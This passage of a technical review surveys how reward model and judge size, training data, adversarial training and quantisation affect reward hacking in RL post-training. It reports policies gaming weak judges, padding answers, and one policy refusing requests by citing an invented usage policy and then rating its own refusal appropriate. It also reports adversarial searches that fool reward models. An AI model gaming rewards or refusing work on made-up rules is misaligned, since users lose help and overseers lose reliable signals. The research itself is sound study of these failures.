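The 1B model's score fell from 37.0 to 36.3, less than the standard deviation of 0.9 over five runs at n = 64, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they call it severe reward hacking. The 1B model did, however, gain nothing from more than 16 samples, while the 3B model kept improving. The 3B model was about as good as the 8B model on these problems. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the 1B model trailed the 3B model by only 1.4 points at n = 64.

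An 8B reward model stalled in the same way when Zhang and colleagues trained it on solutions from a weaker policy and used it to select among solutions from a stronger one. Accuracy was 70.4% with both 8 and 64 samples. A mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy can therefore produce the same plateau as having too few parameters.

### Judge size in experiments with newer models

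Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) directly tested the effect of judge size in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their policies wrote short stories. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge that they had trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. It was right on 79% of unseen pairs. They trained the smaller judges on its verdicts.

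Raychev and colleagues trained each policy with online direct preference optimisation. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and an update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The researchers then rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess, with the gold judge deciding each match.

A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against judges that gave verdicts without written reasoning was rated 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion one and 1,630 with a 14-billion one. A larger judge therefore still helped when it was more than three times the policy's size. Across the experiment, doubling the size of this kind of judge was associated with a gain of 136 points, equivalent to winning about 69% of matches, while doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 points. These are averages over a handful of runs,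 and the trend was less regular for judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, where the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly higher rating (1,488) than the 14-billion one (1,437).

Accuracy on a fixed test was again a poor predictor of how good a policy a judge would train. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. For one reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

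The gold judge may have favoured judges like itself, because it also came from the Qwen3 family and gave verdicts without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger judge compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by verdict-only judges won 42, about what chance would produce. In one run, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only checkpoint began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly.

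Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, got the opposite result on reasoning. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on scores from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which was also their gold judge. When they trained a policy with a 14B judge that did not reason, its scores from that judge rose while its scores from the gold judge fell. The same policy model reached very high gold scores when trained with a 4B judge that did reason.

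Differences in training may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and found this essential, whereas Raychev and colleagues rewarded theirs only for correct verdicts. In any case, training against a judge less than a third the size of another produced the policy that the gold judge scored higher.

That standard turned out to be faulty. The model trained with the 4B judge had learned to refuse requests by citing a usage policy it had invented to fit the request, and to add an assessment saying the refusal was appropriate. GPT-OSS-120B gave these replies high scores, as did GPT-4.1, the usual judge for Arena-Hard v2. On that benchmark, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

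In this case the proxy reward and the gold reward rose together while the policy stopped doing what users asked. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a synthetic gold standard might mislead in this way, because reward models tend to share mistakes. They also pointed out that such a standard does not measure the gap between the labels people give and what they want. An experiment with a synthetic gold standard can therefore understate the harm from a weak judge.

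### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by using three gold judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. A training judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the met criteria's share of the total weight. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

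Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three gold judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits are worth 200 points and all three gold judges reject credits worth 80 of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. Counting only new credits excludes mistakes the training judge was already making before the policy changed. The rate is a cautious estimate because a rejection counts only if all three gold judges agree.

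| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, about two thirds of what it newly credited the policy for in medicine was wrong by the end of training. The training reward kept rising, while the reward from the gold judges levelled off. Each run used a single random seed, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.

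The exploitation rate at the end of training differed roughly threefold between the two training judges, but their scores on a static test before training differed by only four to six points. For this test, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' markings with those of human experts, using macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the gold judges.

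The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the fault in each of 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, and sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three faults were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. If compressed judges behave in the same way, developers could learn which mistakes to expect from a compressed judge by studying those of the original, but nobody has tested this.

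The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge also got worse later in training on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades medical conversations against rubrics written by doctors. Its score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

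### A warning signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then work out how probable the same policy finds these answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

self-internalisation gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

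averaged over tokens, answers and questions. The gap is normally negative, because answers written to a rubric are more probable when the rubric is there. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the gold judges' reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap and the gold reward stopped improving at the same point, midway through training, while the training reward was highest at or near the end. A developer with a cheap judge could use the gap to decide when to stop training if the reward comes from a written rubric. This wouldn't work with a scalar reward model, which has no rubric to put into the prompt.

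### What the stronger judge did not prevent

The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions also got worse in some respects. The three gold judges preferred its answers to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

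Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims. The link to the rubrics is a correlation, since the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

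Training against a stronger judge reduced the loss of quality in both subjects, but it could not add the missing penalties to the rubrics. In medicine, overall quality judged without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Was the weak judge a small one?

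The rubric experiment compares a weak judge with a strong one, but it cannot show whether the judge's size matters, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini. Before choosing the two training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often several candidates agreed with the majority of the gold judges. The table gives both total and active parameters for the GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-30B-A3B because they are mixtures of experts, networks that run only some of their parts for each token. The parameter counts for the GPT-OSS models come from OpenAI's model card.

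| Judge | Total parameters | Active parameters | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Criteria wrongly credited, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 116.8B | 5.1B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9B | 3.6B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | unpublished | unpublished | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 30B | about 3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% |

GPT-OSS-20B agrees with the gold judges almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B, with less than a fifth of the parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more total parameters than GPT-OSS-20B and does nearly as much computation per token, but it wrongly credits more than a third of all medical criteria. Among these judges, how a model was trained evidently matters more than its size. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies only with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as judges, so it is unknown whether GPT-OSS-20B would also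 be reliable as a training judge. Its agreement with the gold judges on a fixed set of answers does not guarantee that.

The strong judge is also quantised. According to OpenAI, the GPT-OSS models store their expert weights, which make up more than 90% of all parameters, at 4.25 bits each. The 120B model therefore takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on a single 80 GB GPU, whereas at 16 bits it would need about 218 GiB. A judge with mostly 4-bit weights thus matched the gold judges when compared against human experts, and it kept the exploitation rate low throughout training.

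This is encouraging for quantisation, but it is only one case, with no 16-bit version of the same judge for comparison. OpenAI also applied the quantisation during post-training, which let the network adapt to the rounding. A reward model converted to 4 bits after its training is finished has no chance to adapt.

### Larger policies against the same judge

A judge can also become weaker relative to the policy when the policy grows. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimised against the same small proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The exploitation rate began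 near 39% and rose by about 25 points at every size.

Raychev and colleagues saw a clearer effect with a 4B reasoning judge. The gold rating peaked around step 130 for their 8B policy and around step 320 for their 4B policy. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the measurements ended at about step 460. These results do not directly conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who measured KL divergence rather than training steps. A developer who moves to a larger policy and keeps the old judge would still be wise to check for an earlier peak.

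Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, report that reward hacking decreases as the policy gets larger. They trained policies of 2 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Fixed rules and keyword checks determined the rewards in this part of the study, so it did not test the effect of judge size. With a reward that depended only on the form of the answer and favoured refusals, a separate 235-billion-parameter judge classed 42.6% of the smallest policy's answers as reward hacking and 18.3% of the largest policy's. Even so, 54.9% of the largest policy's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning.

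Changing the reward also helped. When Yao and colleagues added a keyword comparison with a reference answer, the rate for the largest policy fell to 11.9%. A further keyword check, meant to confirm that the policy had used the image, instead raised the smallest policy's rate from 25.5% to 27.7%. On a separate task with charts, they had a large vision-language model check the visual evidence, and hacking fell.

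## Small reward models on benchmarks and on manipulated answers

Several small reward models now match models ten to a hundred times their size on standard benchmarks. Studies disagree on whether they do as well on answers altered to win a high score.

### TinyRM: 400 million parameters against 70 billion

Pan's TinyRM family is the most extreme case for small reward models. Each specialist model covers one area of RewardBench, and the comparison model, Llama3-SteerLM-RM, has 70 billion parameters.

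| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three smaller specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One all-purpose model | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The larger reasoning specialist came out slightly ahead of a network 175 times its size, and the safety specialist was 3.5 points behind.

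The specialists start from ModernBERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Most language models use only the preceding words. Pan turned the choice between two answers into a fill-in-the-blank task. The input is an instruction, two answers numbered 0 and 1, and a closing sentence with a blank for the number of the better answer. Training raises the probability of the correct number. This worked better than two more conventional designs, one with a scoring head on the hidden states and one that labelled every token as part of a good or a bad answer.

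Pan also changed only a small part of the network for the reasoning task. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every number in a weight matrix W. Low-rank tuning keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices. If W is 1,000 × 1,000, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while low-rank tuning with a rank of 8 adjusts only the 16,000 in the thin matrices, which are 1,000 × 8 and 8 × 1,000. TinyRM uses a variant called DoRA, which first splits the weights into magnitudes and directions and applies the low-rank change to the directions. Pan froze the lower layers as well, to preserve the network's general knowledge of language. The best reasoning runs used DoRA, which suggests that the pretrained network already had much of the ability it needed, but Pan did not measure each technique's contribution separately.

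Pan acknowledges that the comparison with the 70B model is not like for like. In the official RewardBench test, a reward model scores each answer separately. TinyRM takes both answers as input at once, which probably makes it easier to spot small differences, such as a single changed line in a program. The format also limits how developers can use the model, because it picks a winner without giving a score. Picking the best of 16 answers takes 15 comparisons in a knockout, or 120 if every pair is compared, and the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

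Chat was the weakest area. Extra training on conversations raised the score from 78.8 to 83.9, well short of 89.7. The all-purpose model scored below even the 150M specialists, and averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good all-purpose model either. A developer would therefore have to route each prompt to the right specialist, which is awkward when a prompt belongs to two areas, such as a request for harmful code.

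### Skywork-Reward-V2: better data for the usual design

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) focused on the training data and kept the ordinary scalar reward model and Bradley–Terry loss. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used 26 million of them to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The curation had two stages. In the first, human annotators checked pairs with the help of search engines, code execution and AI assistants. The team trained a reward model and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each pair that the model ranked wrongly, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. For each pair it ranked correctly, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct choice. A correct ranking with p = 0.9 led to one new pair, and one with p = 0.6 led to four.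 Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The second stage needed no human labour. It kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with the pair's existing label, and otherwise used language models to judge the pair. Another filter used a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs.

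The table compares the two smallest models with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the highest average among earlier open reward models.

| Benchmark | Skywork 0.6B | Skywork 1.7B | Earlier 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 76.5 |
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 65.3 | 67.6 | 64.2 |
| PPE Correctness (checkable answers) | 68.3 | 70.5 | 64.4 |
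| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 74.5 | 78.1 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench (substance against style) | 74.4 | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| JudgeBench (difficult questions) | 67.6 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
| Average | 70.9 | 75.2 | 73.8 |

The 1.7B model is ahead on five of the seven benchmarks, and the 0.6B model on three. The 0.6B model's average score is close to 71.2, the average for the best 27B models of the previous generation.

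The 1.7B model scores 8.2 points below the 70B model on RewardBench 2, and 6.3 of those points come from the ties domain, where it scores 48.7 and the 70B model scores 86.2. Since ties questions depend on the gaps between scores, the small model seems to rank answers well but space their scores badly. Among the series' Qwen3-based models, the ties score rises with size, from 34.0 at 0.6B to 72.9 at 8B. The 70B model also does better in the safety domain, failing 3.6% of items against 10.9% for the 1.7B model.

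The benefit came more from the quality of the data than from its quantity. Training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the average score. An 8B model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, beat the earlier 70B model. In a smaller test of one curation round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while filtering by people added 2.3. Annotators who followed the full protocol, which gave them better tools, improved the reward model by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for those who saw only the conversation and the two answers.

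Size still helped when the data stayed the same. The Qwen3-based models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3. The 1.7B model beat a 70B model trained on other data, but Liu and colleagues did not train a 70B model on their own data because of the cost. The 1.7B model's best-of-n results kept improving with n on every test except GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the other models in the series kept improving on all the tests.

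### Reward heads on the policy's hidden states

A reward model can be even smaller if it reuses the policy's hidden states. Guo and colleagues first checked whether these states contain information about correctness. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states over each solution to a mathematics problem. A simple linear classifier using these averages told correct solutions from incorrect ones about 80% of the time, whichever layer the states came from.

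The SWIFT reward head reads every layer of the policy model and scores a response by taking a weighted average of token scores. Llama 3.1 8B has 33 vectors per token (one from each of its 32 layers and one from the embedding), each with 4,096 numbers. The head needs two coefficients for each of these 135,168 inputs, one for the token's score and one for its weight, so it has about 270,000 parameters. The head for a 3B policy has 180,000, and the head for another 8B policy has 300,000. Training used 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight solutions each, labelled as correct or incorrect.

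The table gives the accuracy of best-of-n selection, averaged over three policies and over 4, 16 and 64 samples.

| Test | SWIFT | Best of six existing reward models | 7B reward model fine-tuned on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5 | 52.9 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K | 89.0 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 72.8 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| Code comprehension | 71.7 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 73.8 | 77.8 |

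The last column gives the fairest comparison, because SWIFT had trained on questions from the same datasets, while the six existing models had mostly not trained on these exact solutions. SWIFT wins there too, though only narrowly on GSM8K. A version that read just four layers did almost as well on the three mathematics tests (74.5 against 74.6 on average for Llama 3.1 8B). A program can check the answers to all these tasks, so the results may not carry over to tone, helpfulness or safety.

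### When the scorer reads the policy it scores

A head of this kind depends on one policy, so Guo and colleagues train a new head for each policy. In best-of-n the policy's weights stay fixed, so the head keeps receiving the kind of input it was trained on. The more likely problem is that the head shares the policy's errors. If the hidden states mainly reflect the policy's confidence, a confidently wrong answer will score well, though a separate reward model that reads the text might catch it. When Guo and colleagues combined SWIFT with such models, accuracy rose further on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but not appreciably on MATH.

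Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty, because each update changes the network that supplies the head's input. The same text can then produce different hidden states and so a different score, whereas a separate text-based reward model would score it the same. A developer could instead attach the head to a frozen copy of the starting policy. This would add little computation, since PPO usually runs such a copy over every answer anyway. But the head would then be scoring answers from a policy that moves further from the one it trained on. Guo and colleagues report results for best-of-n selection but not for policy training.

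Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained small networks to predict from a policy's hidden state whether the policy would answer correctly. They then removed inputs until the predictions got worse, and found that fewer than 1% of the numbers in the hidden state were enough. The positions of these numbers overlapped more than chance would predict between two models trained from the same 7B base in different reinforcement-learning runs. Some of the positions a head relies on might therefore stay the same during training, but its old coefficients may no longer fit.

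The same numbers seem to matter for the policy's reasoning. When Xu and colleagues set the most important 1% to zero in a single layer, accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Setting a random 1% to zero left it at 74.6%. If training distorted these states to raise the score, it might damage the policy's reasoning as well as the reward signal. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the numbers they selected may simply be unusually large.

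Some of the predictions come from the state before the policy has written anything. These predictions cannot help with best-of-n, since all the candidate answers share that state. Predictions from the end of the answer, where a reward head can tell candidates apart, were more accurate.

### Deceptive answers and model size

In all the results so far, nobody had tailored the answers to the reward model being tested. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied how model size affects the detection of deceptive answers. They trained networks with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one.

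Three of the tests contain deceptive answers, some with inserted factual errors and others that are well written but off topic or incomplete. On all three, loss fell steadily with more training data at every model size, and larger models did better. Size made more of a difference on six tests with objectively correct answers, such as working code. With more data, the 1.5B model improved on none of the six, the 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72B model improved on all six. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no clear improvement at any size.

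Wang and colleagues also found that the models relied less on answer length as training went on. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and only 57% where it was shorter. The first figure then hardly changed, while the second kept rising. Larger models also relied less on length. A reward model that is too small, or has seen too little data, is therefore more likely to reward padding.

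The advantage of size shrank after a second round of training on human preference data, for which Wang and colleagues used three datasets. On OffsetBias, a test of polished but faulty answers, the 72B model led the 7B model by 1.8 to 5.1 points, depending on the dataset. On inserted factual errors, the results ranged from a 1.6-point lead for the 7B model to a 1.9-point lead for the 72B model. On the harmlessness part of RMB, the 7B model led by 2.5 to 3.8 points across the three datasets.

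### Flawed answers that match the good ones in form

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 answer pairs. About two thirds come from law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model then introduced one flaw into each while preserving its length and structure. The flaws include unsupported appeals to authority, missing steps in an argument, undue agreement with the user and removed caveats that were necessary. The other pairs come from LLMBar, one of the sources that Wang and colleagues used. The results below cover the 967 test pairs.

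| Reward model | Parameters | Pairs in which the good answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% |
| GRM | 3B | 74.2% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% |
| FsfairX | 8B | 71.8% |
| Skywork, first generation | 8B | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% |

The 20B InternLM2 model trails both a 3B and an 8B model from another family. Results for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters differ by up to 13 points, more than the 10 points between the 1.8B and 20B versions of InternLM2. Differences in training evidently mattered at least as much as size.

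The models also have large weaknesses that the averages don't show. When the flaw was a missing caveat, the GRM model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs. The 20B InternLM2 model was more accurate than the 1.8B version on four of the five groups of flaws, but on unsupported authority its accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 89.9% for the smaller model.

### Editing the reward head

HARVE is also the name of a repair that needs no retraining of the network. It changes only w, the weights of the scalar head. For each type of flaw on which a model did badly, Liu and colleagues took the training pairs in which the flawed answer had scored higher and averaged the difference between the two hidden states. This gives a direction that the model wrongly rewards. They then removed the part of w that lies along these directions:

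w_new = w − αPw

P is the projection onto the directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the original head is w = (3, 4) and the only bad direction is (1, 0). A flawed answer whose state lies 2 units further along that direction gains 6 points. With α = 1, the new head is (0, 4) and the gain disappears. With α = 1.25, the new head is (−0.75, 4) and the answer loses 1.5 points. The selected values of α ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so all eight edited models give lower scores for features that used to raise them.

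The paper reports an average improvement of 21.1 points on the types of flaw chosen for repair, although its model-by-model figures average 24.0. The edit worked better than fine-tuning on the same examples for every model. Across all test pairs, the 0.6B Skywork model's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 79.7%, about the same as the unedited 20B model's. The edit doesn't change the amount of computation needed to score an answer.

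On types of flaw the edit did not target, five models improved and three got worse, by at most 1.9 points. Seven of the eight also did better on the hard part of RM-Bench, but this is not an independent check because Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. The method needs examples of a flaw to remove it. They also did not train policies with the edited models, and a policy under optimisation pressure might find a direction that the edit had not removed.

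### Flaws found by searching

In the tests above, every reward model scores the same flawed answers. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, instead searched for weaknesses in each model separately. They took 100 RewardBench 2 prompts on which the models ranked the good answer first, and altered the three bad answers to each prompt in up to 512 steps. An attack succeeded if a bad answer then scored higher than the good one. In a separate test, they inserted unrelated sentences into good answers and counted how often this raised the score.

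The table shows the results for three Skywork-V2 models trained on the same 26 million pairs. The average number of steps is in brackets, with failed attempts counted as 512 steps.

| Alteration | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Word swaps that use the model's weights | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Swaps for plausible words | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
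| Unrelated sentence inserted | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3B model was the most robust to edits, and the 8B model was no more robust than the 1B model. With 300 altered answers per model, the two-point difference between the 1B and 8B models on simple edits is within sampling error, but the 3B model's lead of more than 25 points is not. Inserted sentences raised scores most often with the 8B model, but did so rarely. The comparison cannot explain why the 3B model did best, because it covers only three models and one of them is built on a different generation of Llama.

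### Adversarial training and its effect on the policy

Tamber and colleagues also tried to make reward models more robust by training them on altered answers. For each answer they made an altered copy and added a penalty to the loss,

w × max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²

where r is the score and w the strength of the penalty. A copy that scores 0.5 above the original adds 0.25w, and a copy that scores lower adds nothing. The combined version of the method used simple edits, word swaps and inserted sentences, and also trained the model to withstand small disturbances in the numbers that represent each token.

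| | 3B reward model, ordinary training | 3B reward model, combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits succeed | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Swaps using the model's weights succeed | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Swaps for plausible words succeed | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence raises the score | 2.33% | 0.03% |
| Average benchmark accuracy | 63.3% | 62.9% |

Robustness improved with almost no loss of accuracy, but swapping in plausible words still succeeded nearly every time, though it took 83 steps on average instead of 49. Stronger training against simple edits alone reduced their success rate to 29.7%, with benchmark accuracy at 63.6%. Protection against one kind of alteration did not reliably extend to the others.

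The researchers then trained 8B policies with 8B reward models that had undergone either ordinary or adversarial training. A separate language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With a weak KL penalty, the policy whose reward model had medium-strength adversarial training won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. With a stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. It also stayed closer to the starting policy. These gains are small but statistically significant.

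Part of the gain may come from better accuracy, because the medium-strength reward model scored 0.9 points higher on the benchmarks than the ordinary one. But a version with stronger adversarial training had nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary model, and the policy trained with it did about as well as the policy trained with the medium-strength model. This suggests that robustness itself helped. Tamber and colleagues interpret the results as a reduction in reward hacking, but a lower KL divergence and the preferences of one judge are indirect evidence for that.

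### Why the studies disagree about size

The studies differ in whether the larger and smaller models had the same training data and in where the flawed answers came from.

| Study | Sizes | Same training data at every size? | Flawed answers | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5B–72B | Yes | Fixed in advance | Detection improves |
| *HARVE* | 0.6B–20B | No | Fixed in advance | Improves within one family, irregular across families |
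| Tamber and colleagues | 1B–8B | Yes | Searched for, model by model | No steady trend |

Differences in training data can explain why the 20B model in *HARVE* trails smaller ones, but not the results of Tamber and colleagues, whose three models were all trained on the same pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a fixed test in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports accuracies for these three models of 57.8% at 1B, 67.8% at 3B and 86.5% at 8B. The same models therefore improve steadily with size on fixed flaws but show no such trend when someone searches for flaws.

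A fixed test measures how often typical flaws fool a reward model, but a search, such as best-of-n with a large n, needs to find only one flaw that does. If one altered answer in 1,000 fools a small reward model and one in 10,000 fools a larger one, the larger model will make about a tenth as many errors on a fixed test of such answers, but a search through 100,000 random alterations will almost certainly find at least one that fools each model.

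Tamber and colleagues found that attacks on document retrievers, which score texts for relevance to a query, succeeded more often with a larger search budget. With up to 128 steps, simple edits succeeded in 72.2% of attempts on an ordinary retriever and 9.3% on an adversarially trained one. With up to 512 steps and more alternatives at each step, they succeeded in 99.7% and 78.0%. A large budget does not fully explain the reward-model results, though. Attacks on the 8B model took fewer steps than attacks on the 3B model, whereas they should have taken more if the 8B model had simply been harder to fool.

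More and better training data may help even against a search. The 3B Skywork model and the 3B model that Tamber and colleagues trained start from the same Llama network. Simple edits succeeded 57.3% of the time against the Skywork model, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs, and 93.3% of the time against the other, which was trained on far fewer. The two also differ in other training details, so data may not be the only cause.

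Training a policy is also a search for high scores, and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues larger reward models did take longer to exploit. But that search is mostly among answers the policy is already fairly likely to write, whereas many of the altered texts in the robustness tests are close to gibberish. Using a larger reward model may therefore help more with the scoring mistakes a policy is likely to find than with the worst mistakes the reward model can make.

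## How quantisation changes a reward score

Quantisation keeps every parameter of a reward model but rounds each one to a nearby value that takes fewer bits to store. The error in each parameter is small and easy to calculate. The effect of these errors on a ranking of answers depends mostly on how close the answers' scores were before quantisation.

### Rounding four weights

To store a group of weights in 4 bits, a program chooses a scale factor, divides each weight by it and rounds the result to a whole number from −7 to 7. (Four bits allow sixteen codes, and this symmetric version leaves one unused.) Multiplying the whole number by the scale factor gives an approximation of the original weight. The simplest scale factor is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7.

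For the weights 0.7, −0.3, 0.12 and 0.04, the scale factor is 0.1. The codes are 7, −3, 1 and 0, so the restored weights are 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. The two large weights are unchanged, but the smallest becomes zero. Rounding can change a weight by at most half the scale factor, or 0.05.

If an outlier weight of 2.8 joins the group, the scale factor rises to 0.4 and the first four weights round to 0.8, −0.4, 0 and 0. Suppose the input to each of these four weights is 1. Before rounding, they contribute 0.56 to the layer's output. After rounding, they contribute 0.5 without the outlier and 0.4 with it.

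The program can also keep the scale factor at 0.1 and clip the outlier to the largest value on the grid. The first four weights then round as accurately as before, but 2.8 becomes 0.7. This error grows with the size of the outlier, so clipping works better for mild outliers than for extreme ones.

Quantising weights in smaller groups, each with its own scale factor, limits the damage from outliers, because an outlier reduces the precision only of the weights in its group. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) measured this effect on Laya, a 421-million-parameter network that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options. At 4 bits, using one scale factor per weight matrix changed 76% of Laya's decisions, compared with 9.6% for one per channel (a row of the matrix) and 5.5% for one per 32 weights.

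### Number formats

INT8 has 256 evenly spaced values and INT4 has 16. FP8 and NVFP4 are floating-point formats, so the gaps between values widen as the numbers get larger. In the most common version of FP8, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2, and 1 apart between 8 and 16. In NVFP4, each weight is plus or minus 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times the scale factor. The table shows the same four weights in INT4 and NVFP4, ignoring the rounding of NVFP4's own scale factor.

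| Original weight | INT4 | INT4 with 2.8 in the group | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
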